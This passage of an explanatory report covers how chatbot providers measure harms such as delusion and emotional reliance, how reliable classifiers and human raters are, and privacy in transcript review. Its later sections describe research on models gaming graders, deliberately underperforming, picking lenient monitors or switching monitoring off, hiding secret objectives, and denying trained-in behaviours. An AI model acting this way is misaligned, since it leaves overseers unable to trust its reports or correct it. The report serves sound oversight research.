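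Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic, so if many programmers moved to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if its behavior didn't change.

### Checks on the classifiers

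To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, with only four levels, a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

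Fifty conversations are also too few to test the severe rates. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion, which is 1% of the 110,233 that passed the first screen. If the classifier wrongly gave this rating to 1% of the harmless conversations it rated, false alarms could account for nearly all of them. Even if it raised no false alarms on 50 harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. Correcting for classifier error would therefore require far more human ratings. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

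The authority scale was meant to identify users who treated the chatbot as their superior, but it also flagged the opposite. Among 539 conversations that scored highly on it, the second most common pattern was users making the chatbot defer to them, for example by having it call them "Master".

By contrast, the first screen misses cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Both this test and the human ratings used conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People tend to press those buttons when an answer is notably good or bad, so the classifiers may perform differently on ordinary traffic.

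### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also ran the classifiers on more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Conversations received a smaller share of thumbs-up than average in some of the cases where the text suggested that harm had followed. This was true of conversations with signs that users regretted acting on Claude's output, such as sending a message it had drafted ("it wasn't me"). It was also true of conversations with signs that a user's value judgements had shifted, but the researchers had found no true example on which to test the classifier for such shifts. Users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations above average, so a provider that looked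 for delusional conversations among the thumbs-down would miss many of them.

In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had taken an action they regretted. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. But the figures are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, and the researchers checked these classifiers against only a handful of examples.

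In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models shortly before, but the researchers could not establish the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started sending feedback. The researchers had to use feedback data for the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

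Anthropic has since used the same tool to change how Claude behaves. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their personal lives. A classifier judged Claude sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or to praise, in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic wrote training scenarios based on the relationship conversations. It then had models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In those about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

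The 9% is a share of the conversations in which people asked for guidance. The same cases make up about 0.5% of all 639,000 conversations, because most people were asking for something else.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
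|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap because one person can show signs of more than one. For suicide, the two columns also use different definitions. OpenAI counted users whose conversations included explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but its message count is broader and includes any message with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

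The Decoder calculated that 0.07% of about 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million, which would make the figure about 630,000 if the rate had stayed the same. The update mentions new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gives no new rates.

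OpenAI warns that these signs are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. If half of the 560,000 were false alarms, the true number would be 280,000 plus however many people the system had missed. OpenAI did not publish the share of false alarms, the share of misses or the sample size.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's answers in serious mental-health situations, and OpenAI reported that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. This rate does not measure how well OpenAI's system recognises a user in distress. It does limit how well any classifier can grade the answers, because a classifier cannot agree with both clinicians when they disagree with each other.

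OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of answers in real traffic that fell short of its standards. The rate fell by about 65% for both mental-health emergencies and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not give the rates before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how many such answers remained.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a smaller study, had clinicians check part of the count. The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users of the mental-health app Ash who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For September, two psychologists read every conversation that the model flagged at least once but the app's own safety classifier had passed, and a third settled disagreements. This focused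 the psychologists' limited time on the classifier's probable misses, but they did not read conversations that both programs passed, so any cases that both missed would go undetected. For December, psychologists read a conversation only if the model flagged it in three of the four checks, so a fall in confirmed misses between the two months could be due only to the stricter rule.

### Comparing the two companies

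OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania and Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion are nearly equal, but they measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, however well the chatbot responded, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. If someone believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and the chatbot gently contradicts them, only OpenAI's figure includes the case. Anthropic's figure could include conversations that OpenAI's leaves out, such as one in which the chatbot keeps telling a healthy person that their husband is poisoning them.

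The two studies report the most similar rates for emotional attachment. OpenAI found signs of it in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, and Anthropic found severe attachment in about 0.08% of conversations. A rate per conversation usually falls between the rates per message and per user, so these results are compatible. But if Anthropic's moderate cases are included, its rate rises to about 0.3%, twice OpenAI's rate per user. OpenAI's category, "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", could correspond to either the severe or the moderate level.

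OpenAI counts weekly users and Anthropic counts conversations, so a person who treats the chatbot as a partner and starts a new conversation with it every day would count once in a week of OpenAI's data and seven times in a week of Anthropic's. The figures therefore can't be used to tell which chatbot's users are more attached to it. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between providers because the models behave differently and attract different people. They published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could run the same count, which would make the rates comparable.

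### Who does the counting, and what happens to the user

In both studies, the company that makes the chatbot chose the definitions, ran the classifier and decided what to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the count, and a company could choose a narrower definition or not publish at all. The figures may still be accurate, and Anthropic did publish some unwelcome results, including the rising trend and users' approval of harmful conversations.

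In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its data: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights. By contract, Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and details that might help people misuse Claude, and the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly ones that described how users got around its safeguards.

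The groups still depended on Claude's judgement of conversations they could not read. Each set of results needed a privacy review, so they could not revise their questions repeatedly as Anthropic's own staff do. Instead, they tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use than WildChat.

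Transcripts alone don't show what later happened to the people in them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that when a harm is too private for people to report, measuring it requires prevalence surveys as well as providers' data. Hospitals can count some of the outcomes directly. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reported on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. But a count of patients doesn't show how many other people had similar conversations and stayed well. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after Claude gives them guidance, to learn whether they followed it and what happened next.

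## How reliably transcripts are read, and what it costs in privacy

Even with a perfect random sample, reviewers can report the wrong rate if they misjudge what they read. How often they misjudge depends on what they are asked to assess. Counting the sentences in a reply is easy, but two careful readers may disagree about whether the reply flattered the user.

### Comparing a chatbot with its instructions

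*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compared a chatbot's behaviour with its system prompt. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and guided young adults through four sessions of reflection on their careers. It was part of a randomised trial, run twice, in which a comparison group answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger study, people who used the chatbot ended slightly less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful, than those who took the written survey. To find out why, Nepal and colleagues labelled all 17,930 messages from the chatbot and the participants.

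The trial's organisers rewrote the system prompt between the two studies, so some instructions appeared in only one of them.

| Instruction | Study | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
| End each session with a set procedure | Both | Complied in 97% to 98% of sessions |
| Ask one question at a time | First | Asked several at once in 39% of turns |
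| Collect at least 15 responses per session | First | Reached 15 in 7% of sessions |
| Do not be overly agreeable | Second | Praised or reassured in 52% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |

The chatbot largely followed only instructions that a reader could check by counting. But it also broke two countable instructions most or much of the time, so making a rule checkable makes failures easy to see but does not ensure that a model will follow it. The instruction to challenge people seems to have had no effect, since the chatbot had already challenged them in 1.1% of turns in the first study, when the prompt did not mention it. The stronger wording about praise may have helped, since the rate of praise fell from 84% to 52%, although the participants had changed as well as the prompt. About 40% of the praise was brief openers such as "Great",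 which leaves substantive praise in roughly a third of turns.

A reviewer reading a few of these transcripts could easily miss the lack of challenge, because any single supportive reply looks fine and the pattern becomes obvious only when someone counts. Compliance with the length limit also fell during a session, from 82% of replies early on to 62% after the fifteenth turn, so a reviewer who read only the openings would overestimate compliance.

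The prompt's script told the chatbot to ask participants to settle on a choice, and this was the behaviour most closely linked to a bad outcome. Participants who were asked more often reported more doubt about their careers afterwards. The amount of praise had no detectable link to any outcome. Nepal and colleagues caution that the chatbot asked again whenever someone hesitated, so indecision may have caused both the repeated requests and the later doubt. Still, a reviewer who only checked transcripts against the prompt would have had no reason to look at these requests.

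### Agreement between readers

Before labelling the whole collection, two people independently labelled the same 100 chatbot turns. For "challenge", meaning that the chatbot raised a doubt the participant had not raised, they agreed on 93 of the 100. This is weak evidence of reliable labelling because challenges are rare, and two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read.

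Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement between two readers with the agreement they would reach by chance if each gave the same number of "yes" answers but scattered them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nepal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.34 for challenge. The following table is reconstructed to match their figures.

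| | Reader B: challenge | Reader B: no challenge | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reader A: challenge | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reader A: no challenge | 7 | 91 | 98 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The readers agree on 2 + 91 = 93 of 100 turns. By chance, both would say "challenge" in 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.2% of turns and "no challenge" in 0.98 × 0.91 = 89.2%, which makes 89.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.930 − 0.894) / (1 − 0.894), or 0.34. Ten of the study's twelve labels had much higher kappas, from 0.65 to 0.90.

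Because kappa tends to be low for rare labels, Nepal and colleagues also give a version that treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely. For challenge it is 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86. This version can overstate agreement. It would still be 0.86 if Reader A had marked no challenges and Reader B had marked seven, even though they would not have agreed on a single challenge. For a rare fault, the readers' agreement on turns that at least one of them marked is more informative. The table has nine such turns, and the readers agree on two.

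Disagreement between readers also affects the measured rate. Reader A would report challenges in 2% of turns and Reader B in 9%. Labelling more turns would not remove this difference, because the two apply the definition differently. Under the codebook, the chatbot is asking a follow-up question when it asks to hear more about a worry the participant has voiced, and making a challenge when it questions a plan the participant is happy with. The main finding still holds, since even 9% is low for something explicitly requested in the prompt.

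The same caution applies to the 71% to 77% agreement among the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, because if each clinician had approved 80% of the answers, they would have agreed on 68% of them by chance.

### Models as readers

Language models labelled the rest of the turns. Nepal and colleagues first tested four models on the turns that both people had labelled the same way. A mid-priced model did well enough on ten of the twelve labels, and they used a more capable one for the other two, challenge and insight.

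For praise, the chosen model reached a kappa of 0.95 against the key, while the two people reached 0.72 with each other. The model was probably tested on easier turns, because the key left out every turn on which the people had disagreed. For challenge, the model scored 0.85, but the key can have contained only a handful of challenges. Nepal and colleagues also had both models label the whole collection, and the models' agreement with each other on the ten shared labels ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.89. This shows that the results do not depend much on the choice of model, though two models can make the same mistake.

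### Scoring replies instead of harm

Some harms are not visible in a transcript, however well someone reads it. An affectionate reply may comfort one user and deepen another's dependence. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, therefore look for things a chatbot does that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. They chose eight risk factors. Four are claims the chatbot makes about itself: that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. In the other four, the chatbot does one of the following:

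- asks the user to stay or come back for its own sake;
- presents itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them;
- promises to take the user's side whatever the evidence;
- helps the user spy on someone or expose their private information.

The detectors score only the chatbot's replies. Akpinar and colleagues reason that harm depends on a user's circumstances, which developers cannot see through the monitoring system, whereas they can see and control the replies. Scoring only the replies also limits how much sensitive user text people have to label.

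This choice has a drawback. "You're right to be afraid" is a sensible reply to someone who smells gas, but a dangerous one to someone who believes the neighbours are pumping gas through the walls. None of the eight factors covers this kind of agreement, even though flattering agreement was the most common way Claude distorted users' beliefs in Anthropic's study.

In the best detector, a small, fast classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model then judges only those. Measured against one person's labels, the detector averaged 86% precision and 76% sensitivity across the eight behaviours. Because only one person labelled the replies, agreement between labellers (kappa) could not be measured. The test replies also came from conversations that the researchers had generated to provoke those behaviours.

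The two-stage detector's precision varied across real conversations. In chats from users whose conversations showed signs of delusion, 97% of its flags were correct. In chats with Replika, a companion app, about 76% were correct, with a wide margin of error. The language model on its own flagged more than a quarter of Replika's replies for claiming a body. Most of these replies contained role-play stage directions between asterisks, which the researchers had excluded from the training data, and it is unclear whether such directions should count as claims to have a body.

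The two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 replies from the WildChat collection, while the language model alone flagged 0.4%. The two-stage detector is supposed to flag a reply only if the language model also flags it, so either the model classified the same replies differently on separate runs or one of the figures is wrong.

Akpinar and colleagues warn that the detectors' calibration may not carry over to live traffic. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the replies it scores at 80% show the behaviour. If a classifier is well calibrated on a test set where a fifth of all replies show the behaviour, then in live traffic where only 1% do, about 14% of the replies it scores at 80% would show it, even if the replies were otherwise similar. An operator that keeps the test set's threshold could therefore send reviewers mostly false alarms.

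A single flag is weak evidence of harm. In the delusion-related chats, a chatbot that had just shown one of the factors was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual to show it again in its next reply. Akpinar and colleagues suggest tracking these repeats over time, but they have not yet shown that the repeats predict harm to users. They also advise against using the flags to judge individuals.

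### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that leaked documents showed OpenAI hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rate and criticise the replies to help OpenAI improve the model, for example by making it less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. They do not see usernames. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

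Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the investigation, reports that reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and look for faults such as condescension, emojis and sycophancy. One reviewer said that the rules constantly change and often conflict, which would tend to lower agreement between reviewers. The project is separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. It does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, so a reviewer who came across a plausible but wrong medicine dose would probably not flag it.

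OpenAI says that its Privacy Filter model removes personal information before reviewers see a conversation. The publicly released version masks eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard benchmark, it found 98% of the personal details. At that rate, if a million conversations contained three such details each, the filter would miss 60,000 details. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, makes more mistakes in short texts, and is "not an anonymization tool".

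People can also identify themselves without using any of the eight categories. "I'm the only midwife on the island and I've started drinking again" contains no name, date or number. Reviewers sometimes also see a summary above the prompt of what ChatGPT has stored about the user. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, this summary can show what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. It may help a reviewer judge whether a reply suited the user, but it also makes the user easier to recognise.

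OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. It did not answer when the journalists asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, authorised staff and outside contractors may read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or improve the models. OpenAI says there that it logs all such access, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

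Users can opt out of the last of these uses. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that sharing is on by default for personal accounts, and that a user can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings. The choice has limits:

- It applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.
- If the user later rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation.
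- It does not cover some special-access sessions for cybersecurity work.
- OpenAI's staff and contractors may still read chats for the other three reasons.

A default setting is weak consent if people don't know what it allows. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

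### What summaries can reveal

Analysts can avoid reading individual conversations by working from summaries of groups of conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does, but a careless summary can reveal private details. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested this by planting "canaries" (made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings) in 3,000 artificial conversations. A program sorted the conversations into 54 groups and summarised each group by quoting examples from it. Mehta then searched the summaries for the canaries.

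Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 had a summary that revealed at least one, so the rate at which summaries exposed somebody was 96%. The chance of any particular planted string leaking was only 2.8% (51 of 1,835). A high rate per group was almost guaranteed, because about 60% of the conversations contained a canary and the summaries copied text directly. Mehta describes it as an expected outcome. The result does not apply directly to Clio, which does not summarise by quoting.

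Mehta then tried two defences together: publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations, and masking text that matched the patterns of emails, phone numbers, postal codes or canaries. No planted string leaked. But the masking program already had the canaries' patterns, so the test did not show how it would handle an unfamiliar identifier or a revealing description. Mehta did not test the defences separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A minimum of 25 conversations also protects privacy less than a minimum of 25 people, because all 25 conversations could come from one person.

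The defences removed 22 of the 54 groups. Those groups held only about 7% of the planted strings, so most of them must have been small. Analysts would therefore keep most of the conversations but lose many of the unusual topics.

### How much access to allow

Users have good reason to want few people reading their transcripts. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot. Mehta argues that people who fear exposure may stop asking about subjects such as addiction or domestic violence. They would miss any help the chatbot could give, and reviewers would see fewer of the conversations in which mistakes do the most damage.

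Restricting access also leaves users exposed to faults that nobody finds. To find a rare fault by random sampling, people may have to read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, nearly all from chats that went well. A good classifier greatly reduces that number, so it also protects privacy, but someone still has to check for faults it misses. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on artificial and public conversations instead of routinely reading users' chats, but they warn that such tests cannot establish how well a detector is calibrated on live traffic.

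Reading only consenting users' chats is fairer to users, but it can bias the results. Suppose 20% of users decline, and 3% of their conversations involve a mental-health crisis, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The true rate is 1.4%, but the sample would show 1%. Removing personal details can also make a transcript impossible to judge. For example, a pharmacist cannot tell whether a dose is safe for a baby if a privacy filter has masked the date of birth.

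How much a reviewer should see therefore depends on the fault they are looking for. A pharmacist checking for a wrong dose needs the question, the answer and the patient's age and weight, but not the user's name or a summary of their other chats. A reviewer checking whether someone has become steadily more deluded over two months needs that person's chat history. It is easier to justify showing that history to a few trained clinicians after a specific warning sign than to hundreds of contractors checking for emojis.

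## Experiments on models that report their own misconduct

With reliable self-reports, people would need to read fewer private conversations. A model may also draw on internal information for its reports that no outside reader sees. But a model that gives a bad answer may also give a false report, or none.

In the best-known attempt to train a model to report honestly, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method.

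### How a confession works

1. The user asks something and the model answers as usual.
2. A system message tells the model to write a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including unstated ones.
4. It gives a verdict on each item, with reasons.
5. It lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

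Suppose a pharmacy instructs its chatbot to refer every question about a baby to a pharmacist, and the chatbot answers one itself. An honest confession would list that instruction and mark it as broken. Staff could then search the confessions for broken instructions instead of reading whole transcripts.

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and gradually produces more of what scores highly. The answer's reward combines many qualities, such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model, the judge, scores only the confession, based on whether the list of objectives is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the report covers the uncertainties. The confession's score never affects the answer's reward, so a model that cheated in its answer keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more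 for admitting it.

OpenAI can add confessions to its ordinary training tasks as well as to special tests of honesty, because the judge does not need an answer key showing which instructions the model broke.

### Why honesty might earn the most reward

A model could, in principle, learn to fool the judge instead of telling the truth. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier. They imagine a hard programming task graded by automated tests. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and a trick that exploits a flaw in the grading has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick, which is an example of reward hacking.

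Next, the model has to write its confession. Suppose the judge believes a false denial half the time. If the model admits the trick, it can point to the line of code that does the cheating, which the judge can easily check. Honesty earns more reward on average whenever

chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that the judge accepts a false denial

The judge can therefore be fairly easy to fool, as long as it accepts true admissions even more often.

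A false denial can score higher than a true admission when misconduct leaves little evidence. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user so subtly that the judge accepts a false denial 99% of the time but a true admission only 95% of the time, because it sometimes fails to detect the flattery even when the confession quotes it. A confession that admits only a trivial fault might also score well.

OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The tasks set a length for each sentence. In one, the user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their real length, and such labels could fool the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the rule. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model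 admitted nearly 100% of its failures. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model acknowledged that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

The experiment supports the argument when the faults are easy to verify. If a model confesses that a particular sentence is the wrong length, even a poor judge only has to check the length of that sentence. An admission of flattery is harder to check because it doesn't give the judge anything as definite to look for.

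### How accurate the confessions were

OpenAI gave the trained model tests designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well. *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, a commentary on the research, reports that the model confessed about 74% of the time when it misbehaved.

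These two figures can both be right. If a model misbehaved in 170 of 1,000 cases and confessed in 126 of those 170, it would fail to confess in 44, which is 4.4% of all cases but 26% of the misconduct. The 74% figure is the relevant one for an institution that wants to know how much misconduct confessions would catch.

Results varied between tests. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, the model confessed to at least half of its misconduct in 11 of 12 evaluations. Five of these covered hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. Their combined results were as follows:

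| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to only 95.3%, with no explanation in the summary. Taken at face value, they mean that the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations but also falsely confessed after 21% of its sound answers. At those rates, if 1 in 100 answers contained a hallucination, 10,000 answers would produce 93 true confessions and about 2,050 false ones. False confessions may be much less frequent on everyday questions, because OpenAI used tests that provoke errors, but an operator would have to measure their rate before relying on confessions.

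False confessions also differ greatly between models. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 40 questions about each of four traits, such as inventing citations or self-promotion, to models not trained to have them. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, depending on the trait, and two Qwen models in 0% to 2.5%.

In most cases where OpenAI's model failed to confess, it was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not recognized its mistake. Barak and colleagues report that the model was more likely to confess to intentional misconduct. In an example from VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, the model took a test with a hidden rule that its knowledge would be erased if it scored above 50%. It deliberately answered half the questions wrong, then confessed: "The user wanted correct answers, but we sabotaged half of them."

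If the model gives a wrong medicine dose with full confidence, its report will probably list "give the correct dose" and mark it as met. Any doubt it registered might appear among the report's uncertainties.

Barak and colleagues also compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model rarely accused itself even before this training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often named the objective it had failed, while the earlier version more often wrote that it was unsure. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, on which the trained model scored worse. In most of its apparent misses on that test, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a high score.

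### Models left to volunteer a report

Confessions have to be requested. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, studied whether models that haven't been trained to confess report their own misconduct unprompted. They gave four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) a tool that alerts a monitor during a task. To use it, the model has to state the type and severity of its misconduct, quote the evidence, and explain why it chose an AI or a human monitor.

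The researchers used 50 cases of each of three kinds of misconduct:

- Sycophancy: a maths or science question includes a hint, and the model lets the hint sway its answer.
- Reward hacking: the question is of the same kind, but the hint looks like leaked material.
- Bias: a user asks for advice, and the model tailors it to a personal attribute in its stored notes, such as the user being 68 years old.

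GPT-5 then read each full session, including the model's reasoning, and decided whether misconduct had occurred and how severe it was. Golchin and Wetter call a report "warranted" if GPT-5 found misconduct.

When the reporting tool was optional, models filed about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. This rose to 87 when the instructions required at least one tool call, and to 147 when they tied the model's evaluation to making one. Much of the increase came from unwarranted reports. When a call was required, gpt-oss-120b reported itself in about 72% of cases, although only 57% warranted it.

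Across all conditions in Golchin and Wetter's detailed comparison, the models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 had rated as medium or high severity, but they labelled 474 of them "low" and never used the label "high". An operator would have found all 478 cases by reading every report, but none by reading only those marked "high". These results support a narrower claim than Golchin and Wetter's conclusion that models never report high-severity misconduct.

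The models also tended to choose the monitor likely to be most lenient. Most preferred the AI monitor to the human one. When the researchers offered three ranks of human monitor, the junior received the most reports and the lead almost none. The models often said they chose the AI monitor because it was efficient, although the tool's description did not mention efficiency. Some models switched monitoring off in a substantial share of runs. An operator could avoid both problems by deciding who receives the reports and giving the model no way to stop them.

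The low reporting rate does not prove that the models were unwilling to report. Golchin and Wetter infer unwillingness because these models are skilled at using tools, but a model can use a tool well and still not classify what it did as misconduct. A human financial adviser would normally consider a client's age, so a model that does the same for a 68-year-old may have nothing to report by ordinary standards.

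GPT-5's verdicts also determined which reports counted as warranted. For the maths and science questions, it was instructed to assume that a model had used the hint if the answer matched the hint and no reasoning was visible. The samples are also small. If one model filed 8 reports in 50 warranted cases, its rate would be 16%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 29%.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved. This reduced the rate of undetected successful misconduct from 56% to 6%.

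### Training models to disclose what they hide

A small amount of training on harmless material can also make a model disclose a secret aim. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) call their method self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with the model answering correctly and once with it answering falsely. In every example, a user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples.

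The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the system prompt contained a secret objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one, the model acted as a tutor while trying to obtain the student's email address. After each task, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained version almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted one in no more than 1% of the control runs, which had no secret objective. Training raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision into a number from 0 to 1, from 0 to 0.98. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

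The experiment tested disclosure more than self-knowledge, because the secret objective was in the system prompt and the model only had to repeat text it could still read. The training did not make the model less likely to carry out the objective. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives, partly because some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful.

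The method also teaches the model to make mistakes, because half the training examples contain false answers. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the model makes more factual errors on questions similar to those in its training. That would be a serious drawback in a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep the honest reviewer separate so that its training cannot alter the answer the user receives. They train a small set of additional weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and leave these switched off while the model answers. They then switch them on and ask for a review.

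Dietz and colleagues tested the reviewer on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences in its grading and to deny doing so. One was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. The model never admitted the behaviour without the additional weights, but with them it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers flagged 46.1% of the affected ones.

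The difference suggests that the reviewer used knowledge inside the model that an outside reader of the transcript would not have. It does not show that the reviewer could recall why the model had written a particular answer, because general knowledge of the invented preferences could be enough to explain the difference. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results for the best of several wordings of the question. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single add-on that causes many fine-tuned models to state the behaviours they have learned.

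### Asking a model how it would behave

Before launching a chatbot, an institution might ask it whether it would give in to a user who insisted on a false claim. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how useful such answers are on nine models from six laboratories, running three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as sycophancy, bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools.

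For sycophancy, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The correlation between the predictions and the measured rates is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over models and evaluations, the results were:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
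|---|---:|
| Description of the situation, model estimates its own rate | 0.04 |
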